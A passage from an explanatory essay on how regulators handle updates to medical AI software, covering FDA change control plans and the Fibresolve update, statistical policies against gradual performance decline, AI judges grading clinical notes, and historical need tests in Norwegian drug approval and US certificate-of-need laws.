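Under the guidance, retraining on new data of the same kind is a suitable change. A maker might also plan to accept images from another brand of scanner, support a new operating system, or add a limited new input such as the patient's age. The maker might plan to extend the device to a particular group within the patient population already covered, once it has enough data on that group.

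A plan can't include a new intended use, because section 515C requires the changed device to stay within the existing one. Most changes to the indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients that a device is for, are also unsuitable. The FDA thinks it would have difficulty judging in advance whether the device would still be safe and effective for them. (European law also makes room for changes determined in advance.)

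One hypothetical device in the guidance is software for intensive care units that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must show a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must pass a non-inferiority test against the original.

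The guidance leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original model detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The maker must then show statistically that false alarms have fallen and that sensitivity is above 88%. In the permitted scenario, the retrained model passes both tests. The maker updates the labeling, tells users about the new performance, records the change and releases it without asking the FDA.

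In the excluded scenario, the maker again retrains the model on more data. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and would like to advertise this. The plan doesn't mention prediction, and none of its tests measure how well the model predicts a future state, so the maker must file a new submission.

This seems right to me as a matter of evidence, because a doctor might respond very differently to a prediction than to an alarm about something already happening. But the example depends on what the maker wants to claim.

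Even if the maker didn't disclose the new ability, the model would still have changed in a way the planned tests weren't designed to measure.

### The Fibresolve update

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It is hard to tell apart from more than 200 other lung diseases, some of which need different treatment, and doctors sometimes resort to a surgical biopsy. Fibresolve, made by the California company Imvaria, analyses a CT scan and reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". The FDA received the De Novo request for Fibresolve (DEN220040) on June 29, 2022, and granted it on January 12, 2024 (FDA letter, 2024).

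The FDA approved Fibresolve but had reservations about how it was tested. Imvaria had tested the program on 300 patients whose data dated from 2005 to 2018. It aimed for a specificity above 80%, meaning that the program would correctly leave unflagged more than 80% of the patients without IPF, and a sensitivity no worse than that of five human experts. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* states that the agency "disagrees with these endpoints". The experts followed strict criteria, so they flagged few patients and found only 13% of the IPF cases, but their specificity was 96%. Fibresolve had to match them only on sensitivity, where they were weak, and its specificity target was much easier to meet than theirs would have been.

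Fibresolve achieved a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 87%. The FDA saw a "small probable benefit" with high uncertainty, and gave weight to how hard IPF is to diagnose. It required a team of specialists to interpret the results, and a further study after release using modern scans.

Imvaria then sought approval for a plan that would let it change the model's architecture, train the model on new data, and add inputs alongside the scan. The FDA (2025) cleared the plan on November 7, 2025. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote, describes the first update under the plan. The paper says the plan was part of the original De Novo authorization. This looks like a mistake, because the FDA's review of that request doesn't mention a plan and the 2025 summary presents the plan as an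 addition to the device.

Version 2 keeps the original model and combines it with a vision transformer, a neural network that relates every part of an image to every other part. The new model also takes as input the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out). If any of these is missing, the system uses version 1 alone. In the study, this counts as a single modification, although it combines two of the changes listed in the plan, a new architecture and new inputs.

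Imvaria trained the new model on the same development data as version 1, which came from more than 2,000 patients. The additional inputs were available for 63% of the training cases. Imvaria tested the model on the same 300 patients as before, 83 with IPF and 217 without, none of whom appeared in the training data.

Version 2 had to meet fixed thresholds of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity. The study describes these as the endpoints set for the original device, but the sensitivity goal in the FDA's review was the comparison with the experts. Version 2 also had to pass a non-inferiority test against version 1 with a margin of 10 percentage points. If $d$ is the new version's score minus the old one's, the test requires

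$$\text{lower confidence limit of } d > -10 \text{ points}$$

for sensitivity and specificity separately.

The table shows the results from Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, with the percentages converted to numbers of patients. The FDA authorized Fibresolve only for thin-slice scans, which have slices of 3 mm or less.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All scans: IPF cases found, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
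| All scans: other patients correctly not flagged, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| Thin-slice scans: IPF cases found, of 40 | 22 (55.0%) | 23 (57.5%) |
| Thin-slice scans: other patients correctly not flagged, of 97 | 80 (82.5%) | 82 (84.5%) |

Across all scans, sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) and specificity rose by 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7). Version 2 passed because both lower limits were far above the threshold of −10 points.

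It's much less clear that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed on only ten of the 300 patients, and judging from the totals, version 2 was right about eight of them. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.11, so chance could explain the difference. The study reports a p-value of 1.00, probably because its test compared how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 in both cases. The versions could not have disagreed about 29 of the patients, because the breathing measurement was missing and version 2 fell back on version 1.

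The margin was also generous. Version 1 finds only 41% of IPF cases, so a loss of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now finds. With a confidence interval as wide as the one observed, version 2 could have found four fewer patients than version 1 and still passed.

The thin-slice results are a bigger concern because they reflect how doctors are supposed to use the program. In those results, the interval for version 2's specificity runs from 76.0% to 90.4%, so the true specificity could be below the 80% threshold. The FDA had pointed out the same weakness in version 1.

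The update doesn't settle the FDA's other doubts about the original evidence either. The agency had warned that results from scans made between 2005 and 2018 might not apply to modern equipment, and Imvaria tested version 2 on the same scans. The authors acknowledge that this is not a new, independent validation. Reusing the patients makes the comparison between versions more precise, since any difference must come from the software, but it can't show how either version performs on a scan made today. In its guidance, the FDA also asks makers who reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it. Keeping the patients out of the training data only partly addresses this, because the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on them.

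### Whether the update was needed

A plan must give a reason for each change, but in practice this can be a very general reason rather than evidence that the change is needed. For architecture changes, the public summary of Imvaria's plan cites advances in computer science that allow better performance, a reason almost any maker of an AI device could give.

The benefits in the impact assessment are also forecasts. The FDA accepts changes intended to "maintain or improve" safety or effectiveness, and a new version can pass a non-inferiority test without being better than the old one. Some plans require more. The intensive care software had to significantly reduce false alarms, so its maker could not release a version that brought no benefit. Fibresolve's plan requires only that performance not fall by more than the non-inferiority margin.

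Even proof of a benefit wouldn't show that the additions were needed, because a simpler or less risky change might do as well. Imvaria could have tested the original model with only age and sex added, or the new transformer without any extra inputs. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues note that separating the contribution of each input would have required building versions outside the two specified under the plan. So nobody knows whether version 2 needed all of its new parts. It also did no better than the original for patients with well-preserved lung function, among whom both versions found just 11.8% of IPF cases. These patients have milder or earlier disease and are the hardest to identify from a scan.

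The FDA gave more weight to need in the original approval, when it accepted weak evidence partly because doctors have trouble diagnosing IPF. Changes made under a plan rely on that earlier judgment of need. This may be reasonable for small updates, since requiring makers to prove need every time they retrain a model would bring back much of the delay that plans are meant to avoid.

### Speed and public information

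Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that improvements to an authorized product could previously take years to reach patients, and that a plan shortens this considerably. Fibresolve's history partly supports this. The original request took 562 days, while the submission that added the plan took 130 days, from June 30 to November 7, 2025, according to the FDA's public database entry (2025). If an ordinary 510(k) for version 2 had taken about as long as that submission, the plan saved roughly four months of review for this update and would save as much for each later one. The plan also saves the work of preparing a submission. The FDA estimates this work at 79 hours on average, on a standard form in the Fibresolve file, though that figure almost certainly doesn't include a clinical study.

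A plan could plausibly save years only if each update would otherwise need a new clinical study, which is the comparison the paper makes. But under the guidance, the maker is supposed to produce the same information it would otherwise have submitted to the FDA. The plan should therefore remove the wait for FDA review and leave the amount of testing unchanged. If a maker also avoids a study, either the study was unnecessary or the plan has lowered the standard of evidence.

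Critics worried about the limited evidence for AI devices before plans for pre-approved changes became common. In a 2021 analysis in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues found that 126 of 130 AI devices had been submitted to the FDA with only retrospective studies, which use data from patients already treated. Approving changes in advance makes this problem more serious, because the maker compares each new version with an older one whose value may be uncertain.

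Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The FDA's database shows whether a device has an authorized plan, as Fibresolve does. The FDA had authorized more than 1,000 AI devices by early 2025, but counting those with plans would not show how many makers had used their plans. An update under a plan involves no new submission, so it creates no new clearance record. Users may learn of the update from the labeling or release notes. Fibresolve's maker also published a study.

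The FDA recommends that public summaries of a plan include the performance requirements that a new version must meet. Imvaria's summary calls for "non-inferior absolute performance" and the same statistical standards as the original clearance, but it doesn't give the margin. The 10-point figure appears in the study of version 2, published almost nine months after the FDA cleared the plan. Makers can withhold trade secrets from these summaries, but it's hard to see why a passing score should be one. Publishing it when the FDA clears the plan would take the maker almost no effort and would let doctors judge the allowed drop in performance before any update arrives.

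## How repeated approvals can make a medical algorithm worse

A predetermined change control plan can permit a long series of updates, and the software can gradually get worse even if every update passes its test. Drug researchers call a similar problem bio-creep. When each new drug has to be only nearly as good as the last, the approved drugs can become less effective over time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) used simulations to study this problem in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They think the risk is greater for software because a company can release an update far more easily than a new drug.

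### Small losses and lucky passes

A non-inferiority test, like the one Fibresolve's update had to pass, starts from the presumption that the new version is worse by at least the margin $\varepsilon$. If $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the true scores of the two versions, this means:

$$m_{\text{new}} \le m_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon$$

The new version passes only if the data make this presumption implausible. The error rate $\alpha$, often 5%, is the highest allowed chance of passing a version that really is that much worse.

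Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and the maker compares each update with the version it replaces. An update that is a full point less sensitive should pass only 5% of the time, but with enough test data, one that is 0.8 points less sensitive will pass routinely. After ten such updates, a detector that started with a sensitivity of 90% would be down to 82%, even though each test correctly showed that the update was within the margin.

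Luck is a separate problem. Suppose a company tests 20 updates for improvement and none of them is any better than the current version. Each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The company could instead test each update at an error rate of 0.25%, which would bring the overall chance down to about 5%, but updates that really are better would then need more test data to pass.

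### Which earlier version to compare with

Feng and colleagues require an update to be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one, whereas Fibresolve's plan did not require any benefit. The software can still get worse under this rule. With a margin of 5 points, one update could lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 points of specificity, and the next could gain 1.25 points of sensitivity and lose 2.5 points of specificity. Both updates would be acceptable, but together they would lower each measure by 1.25 points.

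The simplest policy in the study is to approve every update. Another is to test each update against the latest approved version at a 5% error rate, which prevents sudden drops in performance but not gradual decline. A third is to test each update against the original version. This keeps the software from becoming much worse than the original, but once it has improved, later updates can undo the improvement.

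In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA asks for each update to be compared with both the original version and the latest one, but a device can still get worse over several updates. If the original version finds 80% of tumours and the latest finds 90%, a series of small losses could take the device back to about 80% even if every update passed both tests.

In China, a device retrained on new data needs a new submission only if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026). Because the comparator is fixed, small losses from successive updates are counted together, much as small weight increases are under the FAA's rule. But a company's test can miss a real difference, and is more likely to if the test set is small.

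### Policies that limit errors over time

Two further policies compare an update with every version approved before it and count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any of them. The Bad Approval Count (BAC) is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent time steps. In the simulations, the BAC policy keeps this number at or below 0.2 for a window of 15 steps.

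Suppose a company submits a retrained model every month. The policy first gives the model an error allowance $\alpha_i$, which is the permitted chance of approving it wrongly. The allowances of all the tests that count toward the window must satisfy

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{window}} \alpha_i \le 0.2$$

If 16 tests count toward the window, for example, an equal split gives each 1.25%. When a test drops out of the window, its allowance becomes available again.

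Each month also brings data on new patients with known diagnoses. The policy uses these data to compare the model with the approved versions one at a time, from oldest to newest, moving on only when the model passes. It also compares the model with others still under test, in case one of them is approved in the meantime. If the model passes every comparison, it replaces the current version. If it hasn't passed them all by a deadline, which was five steps in most of the simulations, the company must drop it. The policy splits the model's allowance across the monthly checks, so frequent checking doesn't raise the error rate.

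Comparing a model with many earlier versions doesn't require a larger allowance either. If the model is unacceptable compared with any of them, one of those versions is the oldest. The model can be approved only if it passes the comparison with that version by luck, and the chance of this is at most the model's allowance. The sum of the allowances in a window is therefore an upper limit on the expected number of bad approvals in that window.

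The BAC policy gives a company no credit for large improvements. The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR) policy does. An approved version becomes a benchmark when tests show that it is superior to the previous benchmark. The policy limits the ratio

$$\frac{\text{bad approvals}}{1 + \text{new benchmarks}}$$

along with a similar ratio for benchmarks that are not really superior. (Strictly, it limits the ratio of the expected numbers.) Each new benchmark thus earns the company more allowance for later tests. Counting approvals in the denominator would be easy to abuse, because a company could switch back and forth between two equally good models.

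### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues simulated a program that classifies patients as having a disease or not. They set a 5-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity, and ran each scenario 50 times.

In the gradual-decline scenario, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, for 200 steps. In the rise-and-fall scenario, the proposed models improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In the large-gains scenario, each proposed model was meant to be 4 points better than the latest approved version on both measures, for 20 steps.

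The table gives their results for sensitivity, and the specificity results were similar. "Bad approvals" is the average number in the worst 15-step window, and the count of updates excludes the original model.

| Policy | Gradual decline: bad approvals | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Large gains: updates approved | Large gains: average sensitivity |
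|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | not given | no better than guessing | 15.00 | 71.1% | 18.0 | 79.0% |
| Compare with latest | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% | 3.4 | 77.1% |
| Compare with original | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% | 16.2 | 77.9% |
| BAC | 0.00 | 77.8% | 0.00 | 79.9% | 3.0 | 75.3% |
| BABR | 0.00 | 77.7% | 0.00 | 79.9% | 3.0 | 75.7% |
| Never update | 0.00 | 78.8% | 0.00 | 69.7% | 0 | 68.2% |

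The study describes bio-creep as consistent when updates only had to match the latest version, though it reports averages rather than the share of runs that declined. Sensitivity fell by about 7 points under that rule. Comparing updates with the original version prevented most of that decline, but in the rise-and-fall scenario it let the program lose about half of the improvement it could have kept. The BAC and BABR policies avoided both problems.

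They were also slow. When every proposal was an improvement, they approved about three updates in 20 steps, and average sensitivity was nearly 4 points lower than under the policy of approving everything. The final scores were almost the same, at about 80%, so the cost was delay. (The text of the study reports a 4-point gap between the final models under BABR and the latest-version policy. Its table shows no such gap, only a difference of 1.4 points in average sensitivity.)

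The delay did more harm in another scenario, where the company retrained one model on a growing set of patients. Average sensitivity was 82.5% under the BAC policy and 92.2% when every update was approved. A regulator who could be sure that each update was honest retraining on more data would do best to approve them all, but regulators usually can't be sure of that in advance.

### Testing on the same patients again

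The BAC and BABR guarantees depend on newly collected patient data. These data are expensive to label, so companies would rather test each update on the same patients, as Imvaria did with Fibresolve. A developer who sees the results can then unintentionally fit later versions to the quirks of those patients.

Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all have a true sensitivity of 90% and the test set contains 400 tumours. Each version's measured sensitivity will typically be off by about 1.5 points by chance. If these errors are independent, the version that scores highest will on average appear to find 92.8% of tumours, a gain of almost 3 points with no real improvement.

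In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) limit what the developer can learn by reporting only whether an update passed. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the FDA. A pass or fail result still reveals some information, since the developer may propose a different second update depending on what happened to the first. There are therefore two possible second updates, four possible third updates and, after $T$ rounds, $2^T - 1$ possible updates in total. The simplest protection divides the 5% error rate equally among all of them. With ten rounds, there are 1,023 possible updates and each gets about 0.005%, a test so strict that few good updates could pass.

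The methods in the 2022 paper use the allowed error rate more efficiently. When an update passes, its share of that rate goes to later tests. The methods also apply a smaller correction because successive versions tend to make similar predictions. In the paper's experiments, these methods kept errors under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods did. The FDA is researching the reuse of a central benchmark dataset in this way and hopes the work will inform the design of change control plans.

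### BRIDGE

In the October preprint *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) proposes a test that a company with no new data can use to check whether the best of many candidate updates is really an improvement. The standard setup has 173 candidates. Some change the score at which the program flags a case, and others also combine the current model with other simple models.

BRIDGE normally splits 1,800 labelled cases into three groups of 600. It picks the best candidate on two groups, measures that candidate's gain over the current model on the third, and repeats this until each group has served as the test. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times and calculates the gain each time. If $Q_{0.05}$ is the gain that 95% of the resamples exceed, BRIDGE accepts the update when

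$$Q_{0.05} > 0.005$$

or half a percentage point on most measures. Unlike a non-inferiority test, BRIDGE therefore demands a gain. After accepting, it picks a candidate again using all the cases, so the released model may differ from the ones it tested.

Sunaryono tested BRIDGE on existing records for 12 medical prediction tasks. The records came from screening mammograms, an HIV trial, intensive care admissions, Mexican COVID-19 patients and two US health surveys. Each task used 200 random splits of the data, for a total of 2,400 decisions. One of the two main measures was net benefit, which here counted one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. A naive rule that accepts any measured gain approved 453 updates that brought no gain on data reserved for checking. These were a fifth of its approvals. BRIDGE approved 1,199 updates, and all of them improved on the current model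 in the reserved data. However, it approved only about 80% as many updates with a gain above half a point as the naive rule did.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. All the naive rule's errors came from the two surveys, and the difference across the six sources is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). On the other main measure, balanced accuracy, the naive rule was wrong only 0.3% of the time, so there was almost nothing to correct. Sunaryono also ran this test after an earlier test had failed on the same tasks with a different measure.

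Two simpler rules also let no false improvements through. One set aside some of the labelled cases for a final test, though it approved fewer updates. The other was a version of BRIDGE that chose and tested candidates on the same cases but kept the resampling and the margin. The clinical results mostly support requiring a clear gain, whatever the method. Across Sunaryono's five datasets, 38% to 64% of updates with a measured gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those with a gain above 2 points.

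Even a real gain depends on how the measure weighs correct flags against false alarms. Per 1,000 patients, the updates BRIDGE approved flagged about 91 more people who had the condition and 197 more who didn't, raising the total flagged from 98 to 386. If one correct flag is worth four false alarms, this is a net gain of about 42 correct flags. If it is worth only two, the updates do slightly more harm than good.

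BRIDGE also judges each update separately, and Sunaryono leaves a guarantee for a whole series of updates to future work. Requiring every update to show a gain should make gradual decline less likely, but a company that keeps testing on the same cases would still face the problem of reused test data.

### When a language model grades the update

All of these methods need correct answers to test against. A program that writes up a doctor's visit has no single correct output, and clinicians can't read every note, so companies have another language model grade the notes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) argues that once companies use these scores to choose which update goes live, the grading model becomes part of the intervention it was supposed to measure.

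Their example is a note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In a study they cite, eight designs of AI judge did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. A company that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one may therefore keep one that drops such instructions more often. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the judge would still miss the same kind of omission. The BAC policy and BRIDGE wouldn't help either, because they protect against lucky scores but not against a biased measure.

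In another cited study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge and 13.1 points according to another. It also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. High agreement between a judge and clinicians is weak evidence that the judge catches unsafe notes. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, and the judge passes all five and fails five safe ones, it has missed every unsafe note but still agrees with the clinicians on 90 of the 100.

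Abou Mrad and colleagues want independent assessors to compare the updated system with the version it would replace, without knowing which is which, on cases not used in development. The company would set the pass criteria in advance. This comparison and a monitored release may be enough for a narrow, low-risk change, while a broad change that is hard to reverse would also need a trial in clinical practice. These checks would bring back some of the cost that AI judges were meant to save, but only for updates the company wants to release. It could still use an AI judge to sort through the rest. Abou Mrad and colleagues present these requirements as proposals whose feasibility and benefits still need testing.

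### What a new tool or memory changes

The statistical methods suit updates such as retraining a tumour detector, where the system does the same job as before on the same kind of patient. They assume that the reviewer can measure the outcome that matters, that there is enough labelled data, and that future patients will resemble past ones. Adding a tool or memory to an AI system can violate all three assumptions.

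Suppose a hospital gives its note-writing assistant a memory of earlier visits. A comparison with the old version might show that the notes are as accurate as before, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant copies one patient's details into another patient's note unless somebody measured that. (OpenAI's comparison tests with users missed a fault in a 2025 update to GPT-4o.) An assistant that uses tools can also reach a correct answer after doing something unsafe along the way, so Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest that the judge may need to see the record of its actions as well as its final answer.

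Labelled data may be too scarce or arrive too slowly. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developers check its predictions against diagnoses made within 30 months, so an approval policy that waits for those diagnoses can't keep up with monthly updates. When a memory is added to a system, the harm may be too rare to show up in testing. If a tester sees no leaks in 300 independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100.

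The bio-creep study also simulated what happens when conditions change. The proposed models were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The BAC policy approved an average of 0.8 of these updates per run, and final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model. That gap was partly due to when the simulation ended, and it averaged 2.5 points over the whole run. Still, the policy's guarantee no longer held.

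Conditions change in a worse way for a system with a browser, because attackers can rewrite their web pages once they learn what works. These tests also treat each case as independent, but in a system with memory, one session can influence the next.

Feng and colleagues suggest a mixed system in which an automatic policy handles quick updates and human experts do a full analysis every couple of years. A new tool or memory would need the full analysis before release, because the automatic policy cannot measure a new harm until someone has worked out what it could be.

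## Laws that required proof of need: Norwegian medicines and American hospitals

Some laws have required proof that a new product or service is needed, which most safety reviews do not consider. For about half a century, Norway refused new medicines that it considered safe and effective if existing ones were good enough. Most US states still have a similar requirement for hospitals that want to add beds, scanners or services.

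### The Norwegian need clause

Norway has required medicines to be approved before sale since 1928. The original law was aimed more at useless, heavily advertised remedies than at dangerous ones, and it required medicines to be "medically justified". In 1938 parliament added that a medicine must also be needed, and this need clause took effect in 1941. *Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019), a history based on the health authorities' archives, found that parliament hardly discussed the addition.

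The law never defined need. In practice, a new medicine had to do something that medicines already on sale didn't, or do the same job better or more cheaply. Karl Evang, the director of health from 1938 to 1972, made the decisions with a council of doctors and pharmacists. In 1953, the authorities' rule of thumb was to allow two or three brands of the same medicine, enough to keep some price competition, though they allowed 11 brands of penicillin.

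*Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?* (Brooks and Geyer, 2016) describes the procedure. The committee assessed need first and skipped the rest of the evaluation if it found none. If it approved the medicine, price negotiations followed. Approval lasted five years, after which the medicine had to pass again on quality, safety, efficacy and need. Doctors could apply for a special licence to use an unapproved medicine for a particular patient, and the authorities rarely refused.

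The clause had its clearest effect on antibiotics. Norway approved three cephalosporins, a fast-growing family of antibiotics, between 1965 and 1971. By 1979 it had approved no others and had rejected at least ten. A new cephalosporin counted as needed only if it was the best choice of all the antibiotics on sale in some situation, and the experts usually thought that penicillin would do. They worried that doctors would overuse convenient drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, and that bacteria would become resistant. The need test let regulators act on this harm, which a trial that follows individual patients can't detect because it comes from the total amount everyone uses.

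A need test can also help when the evidence on safety is disputed. Doctors once used hormone drugs as pregnancy tests, and experts disagreed about whether the drugs caused birth defects. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* explains that Norway and some other countries acted sooner than others because a non-invasive test already existed, so removing the drugs would not harm patients. The regulators didn't have to settle the dispute about birth defects first. This is probably the best reason to ask about need, since a reviewer who knows a product isn't much needed can refuse it on much weaker evidence of harm.

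### What the clause achieved

Between 1981 and 1983, Norway rejected about 40% of drug applications. The need clause was a factor in 60% of those rejections, or roughly a quarter of all applications. A European survey from 1986–87 counted around 2,000 brands of medicine on sale in Norway and 11,000 in Germany.

The clause can't explain that whole gap, because the other Nordic countries also had short lists of medicines and no such clause. The Norwegian list was also less restrictive than it looked, because the authorities granted special licences for unapproved medicines, including 16,000 in 1977. These medicines made up only 2.4% of national drug spending that year, but the share could reach 20% in some large regional hospitals. Brooks and Geyer suggest that Norway may have been free-riding on neighbours that approved more. A short list is much easier to keep if doctors can order medicines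 approved in neighbouring countries.

Supporters thought that a short list helped doctors know the medicines they prescribed. They also pointed out that benoxaprofen and ticrynafen, which were withdrawn elsewhere after harming patients, never reached the Norwegian market. Critics replied that a short list leaves fewer options for patients with unusual combinations of diseases. The industry said that such laws discouraged research, but Norway's experience provides little evidence on this because its market was too small for drug companies to plan around. Several evaluations found that important new medicines reached patients without significant delay, while minor ones took longer.

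The decisions were also hard to challenge. Evang made sure that no guideline defined need, and companies could not appeal the substance of a decision. In one case, the board rejected a penicillin for lack of need but added that it would reconsider if the company lowered the price. This condition may have been good for Norway, but the company couldn't tell from the decision whether its drug was unnecessary or just too expensive.

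### After the clause

In 1992 Norway signed the agreement that brought it into the European internal market. European law let regulators judge a medicine only on quality, safety and efficacy, so Norway had to drop the need clause, which lapsed at the start of 1994. How well the clause had worked had little to do with the decision. In the same negotiations, Norway fought hard to keep its state monopoly on alcohol sales, and people Brooks and Geyer interviewed thought the government had given up control over medicines partly in exchange for keeping the monopoly.

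One forecast was that the number of products would rise from 2,200 to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few years. Companies held back applications during 1993 and then filed 173 in the last month before the change, compared with about 380 in a normal year. But applications then levelled off, and the market grew steadily. Drug prices fell between 1994 and 2004, though Norway had also changed its pricing rules. The main predicted effect that occurred was an increase in near-copies of existing drugs.

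Norway continued to judge need after 1994. Hospitals still chose which medicines to stock, and the national insurance scheme still chose which ones to pay for. *An antibiotic's journey from marketing authorization to use, Norway* describes the later arrangement, in which European approval permits a medicine to be sold but doesn't guarantee that the scheme will cover it. The before-and-after comparison therefore shows the effect of judging need at a later stage, and we can't use it to conclude that the clause mattered little or to predict what would happen if nobody judged need.

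Interviewees told Brooks and Geyer that losing the five-year limit was more damaging, because regulators no longer had a routine opportunity to remove drugs that newer ones had surpassed.

### Certificates of need in American hospitals

Under a certificate-of-need law, anyone who wants to open or expand a medical facility, or to offer certain services, must first prove that the community needs them. New York passed an early version in 1964. At the time, insurers and the government generally paid hospitals whatever their care had cost, so hospitals had little reason to economize. Planners feared that a hospital with too many beds would fill them with patients who didn't need to be there.

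A 1975 federal law threatened to withhold money from states without a certificate-of-need program, and within four years only three states lacked one. In 1983 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, began paying a fixed amount per diagnosis, which removed much of the incentive to overbuild. Congress repealed the requirement in 1986. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) report in *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* that 35 states and the District of Columbia still had such laws in January 2024.

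States often measure need with a formula. North Carolina publishes its formulas in an annual State Medical Facilities Plan. The formula for hospital beds takes the total number of days patients spent in a hospital over a year and projects it four years ahead at the county's recent growth rate. It then adds spare beds for busy days. In recent plans, the target for a mid-sized hospital has been to fill 71.4% of its beds on an average day.

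Take an invented hospital with 170 beds and 50,000 patient days a year, in a county where use grows by 1% a year. The number of beds it will need is

$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 1.01^4}{365 \times 0.714} \approx 200$$

so it is 30 beds short. North Carolina declares a need when the shortfall reaches 20 beds or 10% of the existing number, so providers could apply to add 30 beds. The hospital might not get them, because a competitor can apply for the same beds.

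The answer depends heavily on the occupancy target. If planners expected the hospital to fill 80% of its beds, it would need only 178, and the shortfall of 8 would be too small to count. Under the formula, past use also counts as proof of need, so if the hospital had been keeping patients longer than necessary, it would be allowed more beds. Planners need another method for a service that nobody in the county offers yet, because it has no past use to project.

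### Opposition from competitors

In most states with these laws, existing providers can argue against a newcomer's application. Critics call this the competitor's veto. In Connecticut, three people can force a public hearing by asking for one in writing.

The best figures come from a study of 262 Kentucky applications by Cavanaugh and Mitchell (2023) for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against certificate-of-need laws. Among applications that went through formal review, the state denied 57% of those that someone opposed and 16% of the rest. Opposed applications took an average of 10.2 months, compared with 5.4 months for unopposed ones.

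These figures don't prove that opposition causes denials, because competitors may choose to fight weak applications that the state would have denied anyway. But denial rates also miss applicants who give up. In West Virginia, the state denied only 4% of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17% because of opposition from competitors. The law benefits existing providers, but it also restrains their own expansion, since they submitted 76% of the Kentucky applications.

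### Effects on access, cost and quality

Many studies simply compare states that have these laws with states that don't, which is weak evidence because the states differ in many other ways. Better studies follow states before and after a change in the law, or compare places on either side of a state border. The table summarizes Courtemanche and Garuccio's review and lists these better designs separately.

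| Outcome where the laws apply | All studies | Better designs only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of competing facilities | Fewer in 16, no clear effect in 4 | Fewer in 7, no clear effect in 3 |
| Surgeries per hospital | More in all 14 | More in all 5 |
| Total surgeries | More in 3, fewer in 5, no clear effect in 5 | Fewer in 1, no clear effect in 2 |
| Prices | Mixed results in 8 | None |
| Hospital efficiency | Lower in 10, higher in 1, no clear effect in 6 | Lower in all 3 |
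| Quality of procedures done only in hospitals | Mostly worse or unclear | Worse in 5 of 6 |
| Quality of care also available outside hospitals | Better in 5 of 7 | Better in 1 |

The laws limit the number of facilities. In one of the most careful studies, Stratmann and colleagues (2024) looked at six states that stopped requiring certificates for outpatient surgery centers, which perform operations that don't need a hospital stay. The number of centers per person rose by more than 40% overall and by more than 90% in rural areas.

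One of the original aims of the laws was to control costs, but the evidence that they did so is poor. One study of four states found that health spending per person fell by 3% after repeal, while another found that hospital spending rose. The results on hospital quality are worse. For example, a border comparison by Chiu (2021) found that heart attack deaths were 6% to 10% higher three years after a law took effect.

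The most encouraging result for supporters of need tests is about medical imaging. Horwitz and colleagues (2024) compared areas on either side of state borders and found that certificate laws reduced scans of little medical value, with almost no effect on valuable ones. A need test is supposed to do exactly this. It is only one study, though, and Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that few studies in this field meet current statistical standards. (They count one study with a better design in the last row of the table, but their text also describes a study of Pennsylvania's repeal in which deaths after knee and hip replacements fell.)

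*Certificate of Need* (Slivinski and Mitchell, 2026) is much more critical of the laws. It reviews nearly 130 studies for the Cato Institute. According to Healthcare Dive, more than half of the studies linked the laws to a bad outcome and only 12% found a good one. Both reviews could reflect their sponsors' views, since Cato is a libertarian think tank and the Kentucky Hospital Association funded the other review. Some of Cato's comparisons are also less informative than they look. For example, rural states without the laws have 21.5 rural hospitals per 100,000 residents, against 7.4 in rural states with them. But states without the laws tend to be more sparsely populated, and sparsely populated places need more hospitals per person regardless.

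### What defenders say

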